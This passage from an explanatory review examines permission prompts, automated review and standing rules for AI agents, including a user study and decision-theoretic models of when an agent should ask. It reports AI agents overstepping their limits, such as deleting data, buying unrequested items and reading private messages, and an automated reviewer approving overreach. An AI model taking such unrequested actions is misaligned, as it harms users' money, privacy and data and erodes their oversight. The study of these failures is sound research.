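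This last possibility makes it risky to apply the 13.6% to people working on their own projects. If real users refused only dangerous requests and caught the same 13.6% of them, about 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous (3 ÷ 13.6) for 3% to end in refusal, which is hard to believe. Real users must either be more careful than the testers or refuse many requests for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

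Automated review can approve actions the user didn't want, as can people who approve too readily. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it could take a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

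### What changes with experience

Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

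Anthropic's explanation is that people move from checking every action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and interruptions show that at least some users are still watching. But people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so the comparison may overstate how much any one person changes. Some of the increase in automatic approval may also come from people discovering a setting they had wanted from the start.

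As in the web sessions that Huq and colleagues recorded, people often interrupted for reasons that had little to do with permission. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, people most often stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

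Interrupting an agent also works only before the action is complete. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can send an email in much less time.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for an agent to ask permission for each one. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Claude judged which actions were irreversible, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. Clearing an inbox or arranging a trip would involve a much higher share of deletions, messages and payments.

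## An experiment comparing three ways of giving permission

Records of use show what people approved, but not whether they would have approved less under a different permission design. In August 2026, Yan had three groups supervise the same simulated agent on the same day. One group answered a permission prompt for every action, another answered prompts only for actions that an automated review selected, and the third set standing rules before the day began. The agent got away with the most overreach in the third group.

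### The simulated day

Yan recruited 113 US residents through UserTesting, a platform that pays people to try out products, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The agent followed a script, so everyone saw the same 18 actions with the same descriptions, in one of two orders. It handled the inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening. The study labeled 11 of the actions as required by these tasks and the other seven as overreach, but did not show participants these labels.

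| Kind of action | Required by the task | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book the $35 airport ride | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Send or publish | Reply to a dinner invitation; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | Call the airport to confirm the flight; post publicly about the trip |
| Delete something | Move a promotional email to Trash; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
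| Access private information | – | Read bank transactions; read private messages |
| None of these | Search the inbox; add the trip to the calendar; correct an event's time; look up the travel time; draft an itinerary | – |

Each person who was asked about every action clicked "Allow" or "Deny" 18 times. For automated review, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, judge each action once before the study, based on the user's task and what had happened so far. It allowed eight actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions, so everyone in that group got the same ten prompts. The rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the first four kinds of action in the table. The five actions outside those kinds ran without a prompt.

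The automated reviewer therefore took the task into account, but the standing rules did not. A spending rule treats the ride the user asked for the same as the lounge pass they didn't ask for. Yan's four rules cover only what an agent may do. Salerno and colleagues want these permissions kept separate from what the user asked for.

### Less overreach blocked, for little saving in time

| | Approving everything (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Standing rules (35) |
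|---|---|---|---|
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

In Yan's statistical model, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). A design can look safe because it blocks everything, so Yan also counted how many required actions went through. The rate was 94.1% for people asked to approve every action and 96.9% for automated review, and it was also high for the rules group.

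With six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one will look significant by chance. Yan corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After the correction, the difference between standing rules and approving everything was still significant (corrected p = 0.0089), while the difference between standing rules and automated review was no longer significant, though it came close (p = 0.0679).

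Yan preregistered the study, publicly recording her predictions and methods before collecting the data. She added the six-way correction afterwards as a stricter check. Neither of her two preregistered directional tests, on saving time and on matching people's earlier preferences, supported standing rules.

The rules group saw far fewer prompts than the people who approved everything, but saved only about 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Answering prompts took the rules group about 98 seconds per person, and setting the four rules probably took another 31 seconds. If the rules had stayed in place for a second, similar day, they would have saved about 44 seconds that day. Yan also expects the savings to build up with longer use.

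Participants rated their experience on five scales, including effort, understanding and how much they felt in control. None of the ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. People in all three groups felt highly in control, even though the rules group let through six in ten overreach actions and the group asked to approve every action let through four in ten. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar mismatch among 36 people who oversaw an agent's coding work. Their confidence stayed the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A company that judged a permission system by user ratings could easily miss that it protects users badly.

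### Where the overreach got through

The 35 people in the rules group faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 in all. Their rules blocked 31 of these and allowed 15 without prompting them. Participants were prompted about the other 199, and they approved 133 and denied 66. In total, 148 overreach actions ran and 97 did not. Nine in ten of those that ran did so because the participant clicked "Allow" when prompted.

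So many prompts came back because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose it for all four kinds of action.

| Rule for | Allow | Ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 31 | 3 |
| Sending or publishing | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Deleting something | 5 | 29 | 1 |
| Accessing private information | 2 | 23 | 10 |
| All | 10 | 114 | 16 |

Yan reports the "ask" column and the private information row. The other numbers are the only ones that fit her totals for the actions that ran or stopped without a prompt.

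"Ask" was a reasonable choice for sending messages. For each of the two people who chose "never", the rule blocked the reply to the dinner invitation, the message to the roommate and the meeting invite. These account for six of the 11 required actions that "never" rules blocked across the whole group. The five people who chose "allow" for deletions each lost an old timesheet that they had not asked the agent to touch, perhaps because they were thinking only of junk mail when they set the rule.

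Reading private information was different, because the task didn't require it. If all 35 people had chosen "never", they would have stopped 36 more actions without losing anything useful, and the group would have blocked 54% of overreach rather than 40%. Yan points out that participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule.

Yan argues that "ask" only looks like a cautious middle option, because its protection depends entirely on how the user responds to each prompt. She recommends that permission settings make this clear, for instance by showing examples of actions that would trigger prompts.

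However, the rules group blocked less overreach because of how its members responded to the prompts. Choosing "ask" can't by itself explain the gap, since the group asked to approve each action was in effect under an "ask" rule for all 18 actions and blocked the most overreach, 59.6%. If the rules group had answered its 199 prompts as that group did for the same actions, it would have blocked about 61%, so the responses account for the whole gap.

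### Approval by action

| Overreach action | Approving everything: approved | Automated review: approved | Standing rules: approved, if asked | Standing rules: ran, out of all 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| Add travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 62.9% |
| Read bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% | 48.6% |
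| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| Buy a lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% | 54.3% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The last column adds the actions that ran under an "allow" rule, based on the rule counts above.

Most people in every group approved the call to the airport. Nobody had asked for it, but it cost the user nothing and might have caught a problem with the flight. Users can welcome an action outside the task, yet Yan's measure counts blocking this call as a success even for a user who would have been glad of it. This does not explain the main result, because the gap grows to about 22 points when the call is excluded. The group asked to approve every action then blocked 67.6% of overreach, and the rules group blocked 45.2%.

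Some people may have been happy with the other actions too. A traveller who approves $12 of insurance may want the insurance. At the end of the session, Yan showed participants the actions that had run and asked them to mark each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". She does not report their answers, which would be the best evidence of how many of these extra actions people minded. The 148 actions that ran show how often the agent exceeded its task, but participants could have regretted far fewer of them.

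The approval rates also need careful interpretation because the standing rules determined which prompts participants in the rules group saw. A participant who ruled out access to private information, for example, never got a prompt about bank transactions and so could not refuse it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimate of a treatment's effect when they analyse only a subset of the data that the treatment may have shaped.

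However, selection can explain only part of the difference. Even if participants had refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules settled in advance, they would have approved 133 of 245 (54.3%), compared with 40.3% for the people asked to approve each action. The last column of the table avoids this selection problem by counting all 35 people, and its figures are higher than those for the other two groups for every action.

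### What people had said beforehand

Before the simulated day, all participants answered eight questions, two for each kind of action. Neither question about private information involved data the user had asked the agent to open. For each of the other three kinds, one question was about an action that was part of what the user had asked for, such as paying a small, necessary fee, and the other was about an action the agent had come up with itself, such as buying an optional pass. The answers did not affect what the agent did later.

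The answers help explain why "ask" was so popular. In the rules group, people gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. A single rule for spending can't say that the agent may pay a necessary fee but never buy an unrequested pass. In another 52 cases, people answered "ask" both times, and all but one of these became "ask" rules.

In the remaining 22 cases, people had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, yet only 11 of the cases became the matching rule, while ten became "ask". Agreeing to two examples is easier than agreeing to every future case, which Yan describes as a gap between preference and commitment.

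Giving people their own rules did not bring results closer to what they had said they wanted. Outcomes matched people's earlier answers 75.2% of the time for those who approved everything and 74.1% for automated review. Yan estimates that the rules group scored 3.3 points lower than automated review, but the confidence interval runs from 10.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher, so there may be no difference.

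Participants in the rules group also approved some actions like those they had earlier answered with "never". They saw 56 overreach prompts for such actions and approved 24 (43%), and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one. They approved 70% of the other overreach prompts, leaving out the airport call, which appears to have had no matching question.

It is hard to tell which of the two answers an agent should trust. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) offers some support for the later one. It found that people conveyed their preferences to AI better by making choices than by writing instructions, and that as few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a written prompt did. But Yan's participants had given their earlier answers by picking from three options, so they did not have to put their preferences into words. Someone who said "never" to reading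 private messages and then allowed it may have seen a good reason in context, or may have gone along with an assistant that had been helpful all day. Ellis and Huang also found that people often misjudged which method would represent them better, so asking users which answer to follow may not show which one reflects their preferences better.

### Why the rules group approved more

Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The group that answered all 18 prompts refused the most overreach, and the rules group did not seem to rush. The rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for the group that answered all 18, although the two groups' prompts covered different mixes of actions.

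When Yan took participants' earlier answers into account, the gap in approval between the rules group and the automated review group barely changed, from 20.6 to 19.5 points. This suggests that the gap wasn't mainly due to more permissive people being in the rules group.

Another possibility is that setting four rules makes people feel safe enough to approve more. Research on privacy offers an analogy. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether people disclose more sensitive information when they feel more in control of it. Carnegie Mellon University (2012) reports that users with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information with larger, and possibly riskier, audiences. The researchers' paper, *Misplaced Confidences*, warns that tools meant to protect people can end up exposing them. Yan did not test this explanation, and her ratings don't support it, since the rules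 group did not report feeling more in control than the others. But ratings were high in every group, so a small difference may not have shown up.

Prompts also meant different things to the groups. Yan had told the automated-review group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about, so each prompt was a mild warning. In the rules group, a prompt appeared because the user's own rule required it, whether or not anything was wrong. This could explain why the rules group approved more than the automated-review group, but the group asked to approve every action got no warning either and was the most cautious.

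The prompts did little to help people notice overreach. They described the action and the amount, recipient or data involved, but participants had to remember the task themselves. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a limit the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

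With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the requests that broke the limit. That fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. A prompt that connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect lowered it to 24.2%. The researchers are unsure about this last improvement because its confidence interval includes no effect. They did not preregister the analysis.

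The fullest prompt gave volunteers better information, but they took a median of 33 seconds per decision with it, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% compared with 91.7%). They were also enforcing an explicit limit, whereas Yan's participants had never told the agent not to buy a lounge pass. Reminding Yan's participants of the task would help only if they regarded anything outside it as unwelcome.

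People may also struggle to stop a problem they are already facing. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Methods based on a plan led to fewer problematic actions, but did not help people as much in stopping those that still occurred. Yan's results are consistent with this. A "never" rule stopped every action it covered, while prompts stopped only a third of the overreaching actions that triggered them.

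### Recruitment, stakes and a single day

Yan randomly assigned participants to the three groups at first, but the rules group ended up small, so she recruited more people for that group alone. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and might have differed from the others in ways that affected their answers. When Yan analysed only the original sample, however, the gaps were larger. The rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the people who approved everything, and 19.0 points less than automated review. The later recruits therefore did not create the result, although the original sample had only 16 people in the rules group.

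If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, a split as uneven as the original 34, 44 and 16 would happen by chance only about once in 600 tries. The assignment may not have used equal odds, or more people may have quit when they reached the extra step of setting rules. The analysis includes only completed sessions, so if more people did quit at that step, those who stayed were a selected group, perhaps a more agreeable one.

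Because the day was simulated, participants spent no money when they approved a $25 lounge pass, and the bank transactions were fictional. Real stakes would probably lower approval in every group, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people would accept in their own accounts. It is less clear that real stakes would change the order of the groups, and only a study with real accounts could test this.

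The single scenario also overstates the benefit of automated review. Yan's reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the user, whereas Anthropic's own reviewer missed 17% of cases in a test on real overreach. If Yan's reviewer had missed the same share and people had answered the remaining prompts in the same way, automated review would have blocked about 45% of overreach, and its lead over standing rules would have shrunk from 14 percentage points to five.

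Narrower rules might have served people better, since Yan's four kinds of action were broad. She suggests that software could learn such rules from repeated answers. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow those messages without asking, but still ask about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, but basing it on these participants' answers would be risky because they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

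### Sorting real tools into kinds

Standing rules also depend on software identifying what kind of action the agent is about to take. Yan sorted the 18 actions by hand for the study, but she also built a program that could sort real tools, which are functions an agent can call, such as "send email". A language model reads each tool's name, description and the inputs it accepts, then labels what the tool can do. The program then applies the user's rules, or prompts the user if the model's confidence is low.

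To test the labels, Yan had three people classify 120 tools and used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, many of which she had chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, the model got the main action right 90.0% of the time and the full set of action labels right 69.0% of the time. It was much better than a simple search for words such as "delete". However, when Yan ran the model repeatedly on ten difficult tools, its action labels varied for five of them.

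Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the remaining misses happened because the model was confidently wrong, so the user never saw a prompt.

The program also labels each tool only once, regardless of what the agent does with it each time. If the same tool sends one message to a roommate and another to a stranger, both get the same label and fall under the same rule.

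## Calculating when a question is worth the interruption

An agent could estimate, for each action, whether asking a question would do the user more good than harm, instead of applying one rule to every action of the same kind. The usual method comes from a 1990s Microsoft program that scheduled meetings.

### Act, ask or do nothing

The program, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) explained how it chose. Each combination of what the software does and what the user wants gets a utility, a score from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The software weights these scores by the probability that the user wants each thing to get each option's expected utility, then picks the option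 with the highest.

In this example with invented scores, q is the probability that the user wants the service.

| The software | Score if wanted | Score if unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0 | q |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |

Acting is best when q, the probability that the user wants the action, is above 0.8. Doing nothing is best when q is below 0.2, and asking is best in between. If the user is busy and a question scores only 0.6, asking is best only when q is between 0.4 and 0.6.

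The scores also depend on the stakes. When the choice is whether to delete a file permanently, leaving an unneeded one in place does little harm. If leaving it scores 0.95 and asking scores 0.98, the agent should be more than 98% sure that the user wants the file deleted before deleting it without asking.

### A rule for permission prompts

Often an agent has an action ready and will carry it out unless it asks first. Horvitz's comparison then comes down to four quantities:

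- p is the chance that the user would object to the action if they understood it. It is low for the airport ride and higher for a lounge pass nobody requested.
- r is the chance that a permission prompt catches an action the user would object to. The people in Yan's experiment who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of overreach, which is a rough guide.
- L is the user's loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, including the effort of undoing it. Reversibility enters the calculation here.
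- c is the cost of interrupting, which includes the time to answer, the break in concentration and any delay to the task.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the prompt fails to catch the problem, for a total of c + p × (1 − r) × L. Asking is therefore better when

p × r × L > c

The numbers below are invented, with r set at 0.6 and c at $0.10. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, which is worth about $0.04 at $20 an hour. The remaining $0.06 or so is for the disruption.

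| Action | p | L | p × r × L | Ask? | Asking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | 5% | $0.20 | $0.006 | No | 83% |
| Delete it for good | 5% | $40 | $1.20 | Yes | 0.4% |
| Pay $25 | 10% | $25 | $1.50 | Yes | 0.7% |

The user is as likely to object to archiving as to deleting, but an archived email is easy to move back. The last column shows that the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of p. For permanent deletion, asking is worth the interruption even if the user would object to only one deletion in 200.

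The $40 is an average. Users would never miss most deleted emails, but losing the only copy of a contract could cost them hundreds of dollars. An agent that can tell a newsletter from a contract should use a separate L for each. With an L of $1 for the newsletter, p × r × L is three cents and the agent can delete it without asking.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares asking only with acting, but Horvitz also considered doing nothing. An agent that is 83% sure the user would object to archiving an email should leave it in the inbox without asking.

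The rule also ignores the harm a prompt does when the user refuses a legitimate request, as some of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did.

More seriously, the calculation leaves out the user who approves every airport ride but wants to see the price first. Their p is close to zero, so the agent would never ask. A standing rule of "ask" should therefore override the calculation, which is better suited to actions the user has expressed no preference about.

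The agent also has to estimate p and L. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) updated Horvitz's approach by having language models make the estimates. Before asking a question, the agent considers the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. For a permission prompt that the user always answers correctly, this rule means asking when p × L exceeds c.

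Dong and colleagues tested this method on two tasks: guessing an animal, worth one point, and diagnosing an illness, worth ten. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking questions for longer when diagnosing the illness. Across their tests, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings. But at the highest penalty in one set of tests, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent will ask too often if it overestimates how useful the answers will be.

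They also assume that every question places the same burden on the user. This is unrealistic if the user is supervising several agents, because one agent's question can delay another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time, one to ask which time zone a sales report should use and the other to ask whether customers can combine two discounts. The paper separately measures the burdens of notifying the user, answering and waiting, and proves that ranking each question without considering the others is not always optimal. In simulations with three or four tasks, its method for coordinating the questions reduced the total burden by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules.

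Those questions are about missing information, which an agent can sometimes find in old records without interrupting the user. Old records are less helpful for permission, because a user who approved a similar payment last month may not approve this one.

### When more prompts protect less

So far we have treated r as constant, but approval fatigue would lower it as the number of prompts grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity regard this fatigue as a core weakness of approving actions one by one.

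In this invented example, an agent takes 100 actions in a day, and the user would object to ten of them, all equally harmful. The agent can rank actions by risk, but imperfectly. With each prompt, r falls by one percentage point, from 100% to a minimum of 30%. To keep the sums simple, each row applies the day's final r to every prompt.

| Prompts that day | Unwanted actions among them | r | Unwanted actions caught |
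|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 30 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| 60 | 9 | 40% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

Asking about all 100 actions catches fewer unwanted ones than asking about only the riskiest ten. The extra 90 prompts raise the number of unwanted actions the user is asked about from five to ten, but they also make the user much worse at spotting them.

Each prompt therefore does harm that c leaves out. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes this as a negative externality, since every unnecessary interruption leaves users less attention for other warnings. In the example, a 31st prompt lowers r from 70% to 69% for the eight unwanted actions already covered. Even if answering takes no time, the added prompt improves protection overall only if the user has at least a 12% chance of objecting to the new action.

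In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated when a coding agent should ask permission, using 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. A missed catastrophe counted as 50 times worse than a false alarm. If the reviewer never tired, the best policy by this measure was to ask about almost everything. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfect for a set number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%.

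| Prompts before reliability falls | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation shows that asking users less often can be safer, but the result follows from an assumed decline in attention, as Turan acknowledges, and may not hold for real people. There is little evidence on how real users' attention declines. Yan's most protective design had the most prompts, 18 per person, while Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after at least 50 prompts. Users may stay attentive through a short day's errands but not through an afternoon of coding.

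An agent's developers could look for signs that r is falling. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Better prompts might also raise r without reducing the number of prompts. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested security dialogs that draw the eye to the most important information. Some of these dialogs briefly block a dangerous choice.

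### How people check a long task

The rule applies to one action at a time, but a mistake early in a long task can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues calculate when a user should check the work so far.

They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, including booking a hotel, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

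Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same way:

1. They *confirmed* whether the final result matched what they wanted.
2. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning.
3. They *corrected* the agent by telling it how to fix the first wrong step.
4. The agent *redid* the work from that step on.

All 40 trials included the confirmation step, 35 reached diagnosis, and 33 reached correction. Some results were hard to judge as right or wrong, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In two trials, participants preferred to fix a small error in the file themselves.

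The model is based on this pattern. It assumes that outputs are clearly right or wrong, and that users don't know the task well, so they have to review it from the beginning. It also assumes that a mistake makes later steps wrong, and that once the user has verified a step, all the steps before it count as correct.

### Calculating where the checks go

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

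T(i, j) = confirm(j) + S(i, j) × B(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + B(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. S(i, j) is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, and F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. B(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, if the later checks are in the best places. The other terms are the times for each part of the pattern.

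For example, suppose the next check comes after four steps. In one of their simulations of image editing, Zhou and colleagues give the agent a 91% chance of getting each step right. They assume that confirming a result takes ten seconds, diagnosing each step takes three, and redoing a step takes ten. There is about a 69% chance (0.91⁴) that all four steps are right and the check takes only ten seconds. There is about an 8% chance (0.91 × 0.09) that the first mistake is at step 2. The user then spends ten seconds confirming and six diagnosing steps 1 and 2, explains the correction, and waits 30 seconds while the agent redoes steps 2 to 4.

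A longer gap between checks means fewer confirmations but more work to examine and redo after a mistake. To find the best compromise, a program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each step, it compares every possible position for the next check and stores the best one. If the plan changes after a correction, the program recalculates the rest of the schedule.

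The schedule depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a 16-step task, the model places checks at nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, only the check at the end remains. If only a few steps are error-prone, the model places more checks around them.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking video game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent made a mistake at the same point both times.

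With the model's schedule, tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds instead of 264.70, a 13.54% reduction. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for the game and 7.46% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming results but less time looking for mistakes and waiting for the agent to redo work. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

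The timing of the mistake mattered most. The model's schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The average saving appears to come only from trials in which the agent made a mistake. Each participant also did one trial without a mistake, where extra checks could only have added time. The accuracy rates used to set the schedules imply that the agent gets only about a third of tasks entirely right. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks, and those checks would save less time. Participants didn't try other schedules, such as one with a check halfway through, but in simulations the model's schedule did slightly better than the best of several schedules with randomly placed checks.

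### A checkpoint is not a permission prompt

The model checks for mistakes, but an agent can correctly do something the user never wanted. If it buys the $25 lounge pass at the right airport with the right card, every step may look correct even though the user objects to the purchase itself.

The checks also come after the steps they cover. A user can reject an edited image and have the agent redo it, but can't recover a file the agent permanently deleted by mistake. If a 16-step task includes a permanent deletion at step 9 and the agent is 99% accurate, the model schedules no check until step 16. Even a check right after step 9 would be too late. Giving the deletion a very high redo cost might lead the model to schedule a check before it, which could catch earlier mistakes, but the user still wouldn't have approved the deletion.

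The model accounts only for time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can also cost money, embarrass the user, expose private data or be impossible to undo. They suggest adding these factors to the model and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. For actions that can't be undone, the check has to be a permission prompt beforehand. When the agent stops to ask permission, it could also show its work so far, since it has already interrupted the user.

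### Whose loss counts

The loss from the same action can differ greatly between users. A $25 mistake may be trivial to one person and a week's bus fares to another. Deleting old email may not matter to someone who never looks at it but may cause serious trouble for someone whose job requires keeping records.

LookOut allowed for this by letting users enter their own utilities or set the two probabilities at which it would ask or act. Few people could say how certain an agent should be before it deletes a file. A spending limit above which the agent must ask is easier to set and serves a similar purpose. If the user would object to 1% of payments and would catch 60% of those when prompted, a $25 limit implies that an interruption costs the user about 15 cents (0.01 × 0.6 × $25). A $100 limit implies either that an interruption costs 60 cents or that the user trusts the agent more.

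Private data is harder to value. Someone who never wants an agent to read their bank records may not be able to name an amount that would compensate them if it did. A standing rule of "never" represents this preference better than a very large L.

Losses to other people are even harder to include in the calculation. Suppose an agent is about to give a travel company the private phone number of the user's colleague. The user may lose nothing, so an agent that counts only the user's losses has no reason to ask. The colleague could lose a lot, but the agent can't easily tell how much, and the colleague may never find out that the number was shared.

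Adding the colleague's loss to L is not enough to protect the colleague, because the prompt still goes to the user. If the user doesn't mind sharing the number, they will approve the request, so the prompt will rarely prevent the harm, however large L is. Software can identify many of these actions. Yan's program labels whether a tool affects only the user or also other people, money or the physical world, and it agreed with human labels 86.9% of the time on new tools. Once an action is identified, protecting the colleague may require a limit that the user cannot override, or the colleague's own consent.

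## Working out limits the user never stated

An agent deciding whether to interrupt the user with a question has to estimate how likely the user is to object, which often depends on limits the user never stated. Someone who types "clear out my inbox" may expect to keep their receipts. Researchers and companies have tried inferring such limits from the wording of the task, an earlier approval or a history of decisions, and have also tried having a second model judge each action.

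### How permission systems set limits

A permission system has to collect limits from the user, turn them into a policy that software can apply, and enforce that policy while the agent works. Michael and Roesner classified 21 systems proposed between 2024 and 2026 by how they handle each step. Some systems use more than one method for a step.

| Step | Methods, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
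| The user states limits | In their own words (6); by choosing from fixed options (5); with security labels (3); as structured rules (2); as a program (1); not at all (5) |
| The system works out a policy | Uses the user's settings as they are (9); predicts limits from the request or context (7); has AI translate the user's words (4); translates them by a fixed method (2); no policy (1) |
| The system enforces it | Software without AI (12); code written by AI (4); a model judges each action (3); the user decides each time (3); the tool's provider checks (1); relies on the agent to comply (1) |

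Five systems predict limits without letting users state any, which saves effort but makes a wrong prediction hard to correct. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn from users' answers to prompts but don't let them undo what the software has learned.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork and Codex on the desktop, and ChatGPT's browser agent. The browser agent had no permission settings. The other four relied heavily on permission prompts. The usual alternative was automated review, which gave users little say in its decisions. The ChatGPT chatbot offered no way to approve actions in advance, though by September OpenAI's help page listed an option to allow them all.

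Commercial agents usually did better than most of the research proposals at letting users change their settings. But once a user let Claude Cowork delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission, even if the user came back to it later. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the permission within the app.

### Reading limits from the task

The five systems that rely entirely on prediction start from the user's request, usually in three steps:

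1. A model reads the request, and sometimes information about what the agent has done so far.
2. It writes a policy listing the actions the task seems to need.
3. The system checks each action the agent proposes against that policy.

Three of the five make the last check with software that doesn't use AI. One uses a model, and one relies on the agent to comply.

For "clear out my inbox", the policy would probably let the agent read, archive and delete messages, and would rule out payments and phone calls. That would prevent much overreach, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the receipts, because the user didn't mention them and deleting messages is a plausible part of the task.

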